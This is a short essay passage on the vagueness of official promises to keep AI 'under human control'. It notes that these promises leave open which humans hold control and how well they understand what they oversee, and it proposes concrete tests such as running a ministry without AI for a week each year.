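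The official phrases also don't specify which humans should have control. A dictator with an obedient army of machines would keep AI under human control, but nobody else in the country would govern themselves. The phrases also don't specify how much the people in charge must understand. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, a parliament could keep all its current legal powers without knowing what it was voting for.

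Governments could make the promise more precise by saying who may overrule an AI, how quickly, and whether those people could do the work without it. They could also test this by running a ministry without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals regularly switch to their backup generators to make sure they work.
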